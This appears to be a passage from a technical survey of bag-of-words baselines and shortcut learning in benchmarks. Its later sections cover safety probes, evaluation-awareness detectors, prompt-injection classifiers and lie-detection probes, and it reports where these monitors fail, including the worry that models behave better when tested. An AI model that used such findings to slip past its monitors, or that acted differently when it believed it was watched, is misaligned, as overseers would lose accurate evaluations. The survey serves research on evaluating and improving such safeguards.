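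If the score drops to chance after ten deletions, the baseline relied almost entirely on a few words. A slow decline means many words carry overlapping information. Deleting the same number of random words of similar frequency is a useful comparison, since removing a thousand words takes a lot of text out of every item.

But deleting the predictive words can't show whether they were shortcuts. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that estimate and control what happens inside models, describes a task that its makers rejected for this reason. The task was to separate unsafe practical help from harmless discussion of the same security topic. A TF-IDF baseline solved it, even on a family of topics absent from training. So did a linear classifier on the model's activations. When the researchers removed the directions linked to vocabulary from the activations, the signal they were looking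 for also disappeared, because the words and the label coincided in those data. More items of the same kind would not have helped. In the next study, they kept the requested action the same and changed whether the user had authorisation for it.

### The case against all single-word evidence

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest possible view of which words are legitimate evidence. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label at all. They define a competency problem as a task in which every label is equally likely given any one feature:

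p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels), for every feature xᵢ

With two labels, exactly half of the items containing any given word should have each label.

Their main example is *amazing* in film reviews. They accept that reviews with this word are usually positive, but a competent reader knows that it can also occur in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. A model that has learned the correlation has learned something about how reviewers tend to write. Using the word makes sense for sorting reviews accurately, but it interferes with testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Similarly, a content filter may as well use *bomb*, but a benchmark meant to test judgement of harm has to include items on which the word is misleading.

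To model how bias enters a dataset, the paper imagines a person who draws items from an unbiased source. Whenever an item contains a certain word and has the "wrong" label, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Of the items containing the word, half have the favoured label and all of those survive. The other half survive with probability 1 − r. The favoured label's share is therefore

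p = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is 0.5 when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. The 65% for *download* corresponds to r = 0.46, as if someone had discarded nearly half of the harmless requests containing the word. Datasets aren't built quite this way, and Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as an approximation of the outcome.

More data from the same process therefore doesn't remove the bias, and only makes it easier to detect. With r = 0.1, the share is 0.526, and a word needs nearly 9,000 occurrences to pass the corrected test. To remove the bias, dataset builders have to change how they collect items, or filter or edit them afterwards.

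Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large dataset for language inference. Each item has two sentences, and the label is "entailment" if the second follows from the first, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, and "neutral" otherwise. The three labels are equally common, so p₀ is 1/3. Very many words passed. *Nobody* is an extreme case, with an estimated r close to 1. But the words with the highest z were *for* and *to* for "neutral", and *there* for "entailment". Such words are often only slightly connected with the label, but they are common enough for the test to detect the connection. Earlier studies had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, log(p̂/p₀), which ignores n. They had to add arbitrary frequency cut-offs, and their rankings favoured the extreme words.

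Weak links like these may still affect trained models. The researchers gave single words to ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI, and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The label's average probability was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. However, one-word inputs are very unnatural, and the researchers warn that the model may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

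### Eisenstein's reply

The competency condition treats all correlations alike. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that correlations can have very different causes, and uses a toy grammar to separate these causes. Each sentence in the grammar is a restaurant review with a dish, a verb and an adjective, such as "the pizza was delicious", and its label is the reviewer's sentiment.

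A number α controls how sentiment goes with the dish. Pizza reviews are positive with probability (1 + α)/2, and sushi reviews with probability (1 − α)/2. Two more numbers control negation. A positive review is "was delicious" with probability β₊ and otherwise "wasn't disappointing". A negative review is "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and otherwise "wasn't delicious". Setting α = 0.6 and both β values to 0.9 gives these results:

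| Word | Positive share of reviews containing it | Does swapping the word change the right label? |
|---|---|---|
| pizza | 80% | no |
| delicious | 90% | yes |
| wasn't | 50% | yes |

*Pizza* and *delicious* both violate the competency condition, but only *pizza* is an artefact in the usual sense. "The sushi was delicious" is just as positive, so the dish has no effect on the label, and a classifier that relies on *pizza* will fail in a town where people prefer sushi. *Delicious* predicts the label because it helps determine the sentiment, so relying on it is harmless unless its meaning changes or negation becomes much more common. *Wasn't* satisfies the condition perfectly, even though adding or removing it reverses the sentiment.

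The condition holds for every word only if α = 0 and both β values are 0.5. "Was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are then equally common, and a linear bag-of-words baseline scores at chance. Any other setting makes at least one word informative, even if the annotators are unbiased. A realistic grammar would need many more such coincidences, and real datasets are far from this balance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF with single words and bigrams reached an AUROC of 0.83 on sentiment (Gardner and colleagues' example) and 0.904 on toxicity.

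Eisenstein concludes that a word must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that correlation is not enough, and only knowledge of the subject can show whether the word is spurious. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that some correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about a situation is right to assume that the recipient is happy.

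The z-test needs only counts, so it can produce a list of suspected shortcuts from thousands of words. Asking what happens when a word changes, as Eisenstein does, takes longer but can then sort that list. But Eisenstein admits that in the toy grammar, neither approach gives a reason to treat *wasn't* differently from *delicious*, even though only the adjective carries sentiment by itself.

### "Bomb" and "choices"

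Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. *Bomb* occurs in 100 requests, 95 of them harmful. *Choices* also occurs in 100 requests, but 95 of them are harmless, because many of the harmless items are quiz questions followed by "Choices:" and a list. Each word has a z of 9 for the label it predicts, and both violate the competency condition equally.

Editing the items separates shortcuts from words that determine the correct label. Changing "how do I make a bomb?" to "how do I make a cake?" makes the request harmless, while changing "Choices:" to "Options:" doesn't affect whether an item is harmful. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) used a dataset of edits like the first one, in which a language model had made harmful prompts harmless by replacing as few keywords as possible. Such edits work only because the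 correct label depends on those keywords.

However, the word *bomb* alone doesn't make a request harmful, since the request may be about bath bombs. XSTest includes safe prompts that use alarming words in harmless ways, such as in figures of speech ("kill time"), with harmless targets ("kill weeds") or about video games. Röttger and colleagues contrast killing a Python process, which is safe, with killing a person, which is unsafe, so *kill* appears under both labels.

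A word that is good evidence for a label becomes a shortcut when a classifier ignores the words around it. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained to detect malicious requests wrongly flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts. A harmfulness classifier in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) gave the word *weapons* a score of 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening kitchen knives and "other cooking weapons".

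The 95% figure for *bomb* probably also partly reflects how the data was collected. *Intent Laundering* found that words with openly negative or sensitive associations are unusually common in safety datasets, and argues that people with real harmful intent phrase their requests more carefully. On a chatbot for history students, most questions about bombs would be harmless. The word is relevant to the judgement the benchmark is meant to test, but its weight in the baseline may be much too large for other settings.

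Whether a word is legitimate evidence also depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If the task were to tell test questions from real users' messages, *choices* would be reasonable but not decisive evidence, since a student can paste a multiple-choice question into a chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. It concluded that their accuracy may reflect the layout of benchmark prompts more than the context in which someone is using the model. The study covers only linear probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

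A ready-made list of legitimate words is unreliable. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) looked for artefacts in 25,000 tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, and excluded every word in a hate-speech lexicon because those words indicate toxicity. The most important remaining features included *@*, *you* and *is*, which look like artefacts, but also *white* and *trash*, which together form an insult that the lexicon had not screened out.

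### A fake-news corpus where classifiers reach 99%

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) applied several of these checks to ISOT, a popular dataset for detecting fake news. It contains 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 98% on it.

Some of the cues were easy to find. The dataset has a subject field, and none of its values appears in both classes, so a classifier that uses only this field gets every item right. The tag "(Reuters)" occurs in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In a simple random split, 19.4% of the test articles also occur word for word in the training data.

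Verma removed the subject field, the agency's name and the exact duplicates, then trained four linear classifiers on TF-IDF features. Two of them still reached 99% accuracy on 7,766 test articles: a linear support vector machine and a passive-aggressive classifier, which adjusts its weights after each mistake or near miss. Their scores did not differ significantly. The other results use F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are fake) and recall (the share of fake articles flagged):

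F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.981 and naive Bayes 0.956. The features included bigrams, but logistic regression on single words alone reached 0.980. Before the clean-up, logistic regression with bigrams scored 0.994, so removing all the obvious giveaways lowered its F1 by only 1.2 percentage points. With shuffled labels, the pipeline's AUROC was 0.497, so the procedure itself wasn't producing the high scores.

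For the deletion test, Verma ranked single words by the size of their logistic regression weights and removed the top ones from the vocabulary, along with any bigrams that contained them.

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 50 | 0.966 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

The first words removed included *said*, *video*, *washington*, *image*, *featured*, *getty* and several days of the week. News agencies attribute statements and name the day, while websites embed videos and credit their pictures. Deleting the credit "Getty Images" from a false story doesn't make it true, so these words fail Eisenstein's test just as *pizza* does.

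The slow decline shows that the signal is spread over many words, but not that all of those words reflect house style, because a real difference in truthfulness could be spread out in the same way. Verma's tests on other material give better evidence. When the training and test articles covered different subjects, the passive-aggressive classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of that drop occurred because the share of fake articles fell from 46% to 12%, which left the decision threshold in the wrong place. Correcting for this raised F1 to 0.943. Average precision, which depends on the ranking and not on a threshold, fell from 0.9995 to 0.948.

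The classifiers did far worse on LIAR, a separate set of 1,267 political statements rated by fact-checkers. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.54 and the passive-aggressive classifier 0.56. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model with an F1 of 0.999 on the original corpus, scored only 0.57 on LIAR. None was as accurate as always answering "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words, against about 415 for the articles, so the change in length may explain part of the failure. Even so, very little of what the classifiers had learned helped them recognise false claims.

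### Questions to ask about a predictive word

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines two quantities that make this judgement more precise. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits would change an item's correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into an item with a different label would change that label to the one the word predicts. *Choices* scores near zero on both. *Bomb* scores high on necessity in many harmful requests, but much lower on sufficiency. A language model can suggest the replacements, and people then label the edited items without seeing the original labels.

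For each of the top words, it is worth asking:

1. Does the right label change when another plausible word takes its place? If it almost never does, the word is not part of the intended judgement.
2. Does adding the word to items with the other label usually change their label? If not, the benchmark needs items in which the word occurs and the usual label is wrong.
3. Where did the items containing the word come from? If *choices* occurs only in items from one quiz dataset, or *said* only in articles from one agency, the word may simply identify the source.
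4. Does the word still predict the label within a single source, or in data that someone else collected? A link that disappears there probably came from the way the data were put together. A link that remains could still come from a habit that the sources share.

The same word can be both legitimate evidence and a shortcut. In language inference, *not* can turn a matching sentence into a contradiction, so a model has to take it into account. But Joshi and colleagues note that the paid workers who wrote the sentences tended to produce contradictions by negating the first sentence, which strengthened the link between *not* and contradiction. Removing *not* from the data would destroy legitimate evidence, but leaving the data alone would reward a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees the word.

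## Comparing the baseline with safety detectors and probes

A baseline score measures a benchmark. To find out how much that score matters for a particular detector, researchers compare the detector with the baseline directly. In comparisons with probes, fine-tuned safety classifiers and prompt-injection filters, the bag-of-words baseline has scored anywhere from far below the detector to slightly above it.

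### Setting up the comparison

The baseline and the detector should train on the same items and label the same test items. This is easy to arrange for a probe, which can train on a language model's activations on the same prompts.

Using a probe also means choosing a layer, though. A language model with 32 layers offers 32 possible probes, and reporting the one with the best test score gives the probe an advantage that the baseline doesn't have. Researchers should use only the training data to choose the layer, and also to choose the threshold above which either classifier labels a text "harmful".

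Both classifiers should then label a second test set from another source, without retraining, since both may have learned only to recognise which collection a prompt came from. This set should contain both harmful and harmless items, because with only one label we can compute the share of items flagged at a given threshold but not the AUROC.

If the probe keeps its score on the second set while the baseline drops to chance, the activations must carry useful information that the baseline could not learn from its training prompts. That information may concern only the meanings of individual words, rather than word order or context. For example, if *strangle* never occurs in the training prompts, the baseline ignores it, but the probe may treat it much like *kill* because the language model learned in pretraining to represent the two words similarly.

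### Probes for malicious prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues compared probes with naive Bayes. Each probe was a support vector machine, a standard classifier, that received the last layer's activations at the end of a prompt. The researchers combined a collection of malicious prompts with a collection of ordinary ones, took at most 500 prompts from each, and held back 20% for testing. The probes' accuracy was consistently above 98%.

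Naive Bayes, with the same training and test items, scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% on most combinations. This range includes versions that count single words and pairs of adjacent words, so the scores for single words alone could be somewhat lower. Even so, on most combinations, using the activations of a large language model improved on this very simple text classifier by less than five percentage points.

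For the second test, the researchers trained probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test prompts came from other collections, with harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the range of accuracies across the seven models.

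| Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy after training on BeaverTailsEval (%) | Accuracy after training on ForbiddenQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items from the training sources | both | 99.2–100.0 | 98.8–99.4 |
| Dolly | harmless | 79.2–87.6 | 89.0–95.2 |
| HarmBench | harmful | 10.5–30.5 | 0.0–7.5 |
| AdvBench | harmful | 12.1–43.4 | 0.4–15.2 |

The probes labelled most of the new harmful prompts harmless. The choice of training collection mattered more than the choice of language model, which suggests that the probes had learned something specific to each collection. They may, for example, have learned grammatical form. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca consist largely of commands, so a probe that had learned to separate questions from commands would make many of these mistakes.

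The near-zero accuracies probably overstate the failure. Each new collection has only one label, so accuracy depends on a threshold that suited the training data. If all the scores on AdvBench were lower than on the earlier data, a probe could miss nearly every harmful prompt there and still rank those prompts above most harmless ones. Wang and colleagues report this test only for the probes, so it does not show whether naive Bayes would have done better or worse.

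### Harmless prompts in a harmful format

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious, an accuracy of only 8% to 37%.

A detector that relied only on words such as *bomb* would not have flagged these prompts. The result therefore suggests that detection relied on what Wang and colleagues call instructional patterns, the typical structure and phrasing of the malicious collections. Some of those patterns consist of ordinary words that remain after the cleaning, such as *how* and *to*, so a bag-of-words model could learn them too. Running naive Bayes on the cleaned prompts would have shown whether it flagged the same ones.

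The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes now labelled between 82.7% and 100% of the paraphrases harmless, which fits the idea that phrasing had caused the earlier false alarms. But the probes had also labelled most harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections harmless, so they may label any prompt with new phrasing harmless. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts as well would have distinguished between these explanations.

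The language models may have understood harm better than the probes' reliance on phrasing suggests. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, without training them on the labels, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The activations presumably contained the information needed for those answers, but training a classifier on two collections did not favor that information over an easier cue.

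Changing the type of probe or the layer it used did not help much. Logistic regression and a small neural network also reached 99% on the original data for one model, but fell to between 23% and 30% on cleaned prompts. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on AdvBench.

### Why similar accuracy does not prove a similar method

The first comparison alone doesn't show that the probes were counting words. Two classifiers with accuracies near 100% must agree on most items, even if one counts words and the other uses the meaning of the request. Suppose the baseline labels 95% of items correctly and the probe 99%. With two possible labels, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the probe's mistakes are all among the baseline's mistakes, they disagree on 4% of items. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 6%. So they must agree on between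 94% and 96% of items.

The useful evidence comes from the items that the baseline gets wrong, but there are rarely enough of them. The largest test sets in the comparison with naive Bayes had about 200 prompts, so a baseline with 95% accuracy would get only ten wrong. If the probe gets nine of those right, it must be using something other than the baseline's rule, but ten prompts are too few to work out what.

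The main evidence against the malicious-prompt probes is therefore that they failed on other datasets and on cleaned prompts. These failures make it likely that the probes learned simple rules, though not necessarily the same ones as naive Bayes.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's sense that it is being tested. If a model behaved better during tests than in ordinary use, safety evaluations would be misleading, so researchers have tried to detect this awareness in the model's activations. The usual method takes the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracts the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. The difference is a direction in activation space, and researchers then test whether it separates new prompts of the two kinds.

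In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined a popular test set for such directions, 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset. Items labeled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and items labeled "deployment" are real user requests. A bag-of-words classifier with 725 features separated them with an AUROC of 0.993 in five-fold cross-validation that kept repeated prompts in the same fold. Only five items were repeats, and the grouping changed the result by 0.001.

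Over 20 shuffles of the labels, the AUROC averaged 0.515, with a standard deviation of 0.046. Using length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. The score with the real labels is about ten standard deviations above the shuffled average, much higher than chance or length alone would produce.

The words most strongly associated with "testing" included *choice* and *choices*, and those most strongly associated with "deployment" included *write*, *message* and *me*. These words distinguish quiz questions from requests for help, so any direction that tracks a prompt's format can do well on these 400 items, whether or not it reflects a sense of being tested.

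This result still does not show that the word classifier outperforms the probe. Noël warns against that comparison because the word classifier trained on the test set's own labels (in other folds), while the probe's direction came from different prompts, without using those labels. A fair comparison would either train both on the same labelled items or train both on other data and then apply them to the test set.

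### Directions with no content

Noël's other control is fairer to the probe because it goes through the same procedure. Manek (2026) had released a direction built from 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letters swapped. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i, the direction is the average of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ. Noël randomly reversed the sign of each difference:

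d(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

The new direction is calculated in the same way from the same questions and model, but with random signs that remove the meaning of the original labels. If the published direction detects awareness of testing, it should clearly outperform directions computed this way.

The published score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| across the layers compared. A score of 0.19 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69, or of 0.31 if the direction points the other way. Taking the best layer and ignoring the sign raises the score even for a meaningless direction, so zero is the wrong point of comparison.

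Noël ran the control on four models with two prompt formats, since Manek's released code contained both formats and did not record which had produced the published numbers. Across these eight cases, the content-free directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published score. They exceeded it twice, both times on Qwen2.5-7B, where the published score was 0.190 and the controls averaged 0.220 and 0.203. On three of the four models, the published score beat the control by at least two standard deviations in one format, but it did not do so in both formats on any model.

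These results show that most of the reported score can arise without any information about testing, and that the remainder depends on a formatting choice. They don't rule out that the models have some sense of being tested. Researchers could retrain the probes on prompts with matching formats.

The wording of the training prompts also made a large difference. Noël combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and applied all 36 combinations to the same tasks. Across four Qwen2.5 models, scores tended to rise with model size for 21 combinations and to fall for the other 15. The combinations thus reproduced both the rise that Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had found and the fall that Manek had found.

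One earlier result held up better. Chaudhary and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.600 between score and size across 15 models, and it was still 0.561 after Noël corrected for the choice of the best layer. Noël lacked the materials and computation to apply the sign-reversal control to that study.

The same pattern appears outside evaluation awareness. On a dataset of harmful and harmless instructions used to study refusal, the bag-of-words baseline also had an AUROC of 0.993, and length alone reached 0.799. Across both topics, the real direction beat its content-free control by at least two standard deviations in only 3 of 11 model-topic combinations.

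### Where probes beat the words

The results so far come from datasets whose two halves use different language. XSTest is a harder test for a bag-of-words baseline because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest to compare probes with several text classifiers.

Tsatsos used grouped splits for the comparison, sorting the prompts into eight groups. Each group contained one or two types of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts written to contrast with them. Each probe trained on seven groups and labelled the eighth, so it never trained on the types of prompt it was tested on. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training groups. The probes and the text classifiers both used logistic regression and the same groups.

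A classifier using single words reached an AUROC of 0.679, and adding pairs of adjacent words raised it only to 0.680. Length alone was barely better than chance, at 0.508. The best text classifier, which counted runs of three to five characters, reached 0.728. It counted runs only within words, so it had no information about word order, but it could connect related forms such as *kill* and *killing*.

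All four probes did much better. Tsatsos then trained the probes and text classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures needless refusals. This test used 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process judged safe.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Lead over text on XSTest | Lead over text on OR-Bench |
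|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The XSTest result is good evidence that the probes did more than count the words in their training prompts. They beat the best text classifier in all eight test groups for all four models, even though Tsatsos chose that classifier by its test score, which if anything gave it an advantage. But part of the probes' lead may come from vocabulary. A text classifier trained on seven groups of prompts has no data on many of the words in the eighth, whereas the language model had already learned them.

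On OR-Bench, three of the four probes lost much of their lead. The probe on the largest model kept all of it, but one model is not enough to show that size was the reason. For Llama-3.1-8B, the confidence intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlapped.

The probes also raised many false alarms. At the standard logistic regression threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the safe prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful. The OR-Bench labels come from moderation and may contain mistakes, so some of the prompts counted as false alarms could arguably be harmful.

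A second threshold helps to explain the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw. Tsatsos set it so that the probes caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but they then caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Those rates alone suggest almost complete failure, yet the probes' AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840 show that they could still rank the prompts to some extent. The near-zero accuracies on HarmBench and AdvBench could also hide some remaining ability to rank prompts.

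### Probes for the abilities a request calls for

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a different question: what an AI agent would need to do to carry out a request. Each request has three labels, which record whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. A joint answer is correct only if all three labels are right, so random guessing would succeed one time in eight.

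The researchers trained probes and text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests. They tested them on 920 more, including some from new subject areas and new benchmarks, and then on 220 requests whose wording suggests a wrong label. In one of these, the user mentions a report called "Current Stock", gives the number of cables listed in it, and asks for that number. The title could make it seem that the agent has to look up a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request.

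| Method | Joint accuracy on 920 requests (%) | Joint accuracy on 220 misleading requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four language models | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |
| Words and adjacent pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words, pairs and runs of characters | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 |

The sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, produced by a separate pretrained model called E5. They give the baseline some of the background knowledge that a word counter lacks, but they did no better than the word-based classifiers on either set. Knowing more words is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the probes' success in this case.

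Misleading wording increased the probes' lead over the plain word classifier from about 10 percentage points to about 20 or more, but it also lowered the probes' accuracy by more than 30 points. The probes evidently used information that the text classifiers missed, but they also relied on misleading cues.

For Llama 3.1 8B, misleading hints about the need for processing lowered accuracy the most. On requests with these hints, the word classifier was right 44% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the probe 67%. On requests with misleading hints about changing the world, the classifier was right 79% of the time and the probe 97%.

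By definition, the labels for that last question depend on the verbs in the request. Choo and colleagues told annotators to judge the explicit verb and ignore what the person probably wants next, so "find a hotel" does not count as changing anything, even if a booking is likely to follow. Words are therefore legitimate evidence for these labels, and a high baseline score would not be a concern.

The four language models did much worse when the researchers asked them for the labels directly, giving them a description and four examples. They labelled 54% to 69% of the 920 ordinary requests correctly, compared with 83% for the word classifier, which had 1,600 examples from which to learn the researchers' labelling conventions. A trained baseline can therefore beat a capable language model without being better at the underlying task.

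### Trained safety classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples, so it can learn the same accidental patterns as the baseline. *Baszta*, a report from the company Billennium (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), presents one for Polish. It has 124 million parameters and flags hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The report's baseline was a logistic regression on words, pairs of adjacent words and runs of characters.

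Górski and colleagues compared the bag-of-words baseline with a fine-tuned neural model by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. On validation data from the same sources as the training data, the baseline scored 0.868 and the neural model 0.911. On Gadzi Język, a separate set of 520 adversarial prompts, they scored 0.462 and 0.496. The researchers conclude that the task depends largely on vocabulary when the data is familiar, and that the neural model has only a modest advantage on other data.

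The second comparison is less certain than the first. About 97% of the Gadzi Język prompts belong to the crime category, so the macro average gives a lot of weight to categories with few examples. The result also depends on the thresholds. The same neural model scored 0.496 with thresholds that also work on safe text. It reached 0.699 when the developers set its thresholds on part of Gadzi Język, but it then labelled every safe text they tried as crime. The 0.034 gap between the two models is small compared with the 0.2 change from moving one model's thresholds.

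Thresholds matter just as much for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text so that an AI system follows them. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several detectors on four kinds of test data. They trained every model they built on the same 694 prompts and averaged the results over three random splits. The baseline below is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features for single words and pairs of adjacent words. DeBERTa is a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned.

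| Test data | Baseline, macro F1 | DeBERTa, macro F1 | Baseline, AUROC | DeBERTa, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.595 | 0.935 | 0.896 | 0.986 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.496 | 0.753 | 0.673 | 0.854 |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | 0.808 | 0.731 | 0.923 | 0.878 |
| Standard injection benchmark | 0.673 | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.815 |

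In the first row, the baseline looks poor by macro F1 but quite good by AUROC. Its accuracy was about 60%, while a program that always answered "attack" would have scored 73%, because that share of the test prompts were attacks. The baseline ranked the prompts well but had a poor threshold, which the researchers had chosen on just 149 validation prompts. Anyone who looked only at F1 would wrongly conclude that vocabulary hardly predicts these labels. In the last row, one detector has the higher F1 and the other has the higher AUROC.

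In the third row, the baseline beat DeBERTa even though the harmless prompts include words such as *ignore* and *system* to fool detectors that rely on them. It also beat RoBERTa, another fine-tuned model, which had a macro F1 of 0.636. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that the attacks in this set contain other words that give them away. In support of this, they found that adding special features for known attack phrases lowered the baseline's macro F1 from 0.808 to 0.621 and its AUROC from 0.923 to 0.778. The extra features made it rely more on the phrases that the harmless prompts imitate.

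The attacks and the harmless prompts in that set also come from two different datasets, so differences in style could have helped the baseline. Its lead over DeBERTa is uncertain too, because DeBERTa's AUROC varied a lot between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.122. With false positives limited to 1% of harmless prompts, DeBERTa caught 35% of attacks and the baseline caught 23%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a smaller gap between word counts and neural models on false alarms. They collected 872 harmless prompts about security and similar subjects from public sources. No threshold kept any of their three trained detectors' false-positive rates on these prompts at 10% or less while maintaining an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data. The lowest rates at that F1 were 24.1% for TF-IDF with logistic regression and 22.6% and 27.7% for two fine-tuned models. Adding harmless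 training examples written to resemble attacks almost eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but the rate on the public prompts stayed far above 10%.

*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) studied the detectors' reliance on keywords more directly. It found that current safeguard models often depend too heavily on words that happen to accompany a label in the training data, and that their performance drops considerably when the distribution of those words changes. To become robust, the models had to learn to use features relevant to the task as well as rely less on those words.

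### Lie detectors and cues beyond vocabulary

Lie-detection probes read a language model's activations to predict whether its answer is truthful. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on role-playing models. They asked three language models simple factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset had 8,916 responses after human review. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant, even if it fit the character's beliefs.

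In this form, the dataset's labels can be read from the system prompt, the instruction that opens each conversation and sets the model's role. Every false answer follows a prompt that assigns a character, while every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant." A classifier that reads the whole conversation could get every label right by checking for the word *helpful*. Some of the training data for earlier lie detectors has the same fault.

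Von Klinski and colleagues placed the true and the false answer after the same character system prompt, so the prompt gave no clue to the label. Many of the probes then failed to tell the answers apart.

The researchers suspected that the probes were tracking properties that usually accompany truth, and built a test set for each of three suspects by making the property go with false answers instead:

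- Likelihood: earlier examples in the conversation reward wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to give another wrong answer than a right one.
- A character's belief: the system prompt assigns the model a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell it to express that belief.
- Compliance with instructions: the question asks for an answer in square brackets, and the wrong answer follows this instruction while the right one uses round brackets.

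Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The researchers also trained a new probe, partly on examples in which the right answer conflicts with an instruction, and it passed all three. Since they designed both the tests and the training data, it would be useful to try the new probe on tests that others have built.

A bag-of-words baseline would be little help in finding these three cues. Word counts don't record how likely a model is to give an answer, which depends on the model and the whole conversation. The baseline also can't detect whether an answer matches a character's belief, because that is a relation between two parts of the text. The brackets are a borderline case, since many word counters discard punctuation and would miss them, but one that kept it could separate "(13)" from "[11]" without doing any arithmetic.

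## Reasoning, truthfulness and moral-judgement benchmarks

Many reasoning and truthfulness benchmarks pair a question with a fixed set of answers, and the right answer is supposed to depend on the question. Researchers can check this with a partial-input baseline, a model that gets only the answers. Some of these models only count words, while others are large language models with extensive knowledge, so a score above chance can mean different things depending on the model.

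### Language inference

The best-known early results come from natural language inference. Each item pairs a premise, such as the caption of a photograph, with a second sentence, the hypothesis, which may follow from the premise, contradict it or do neither.

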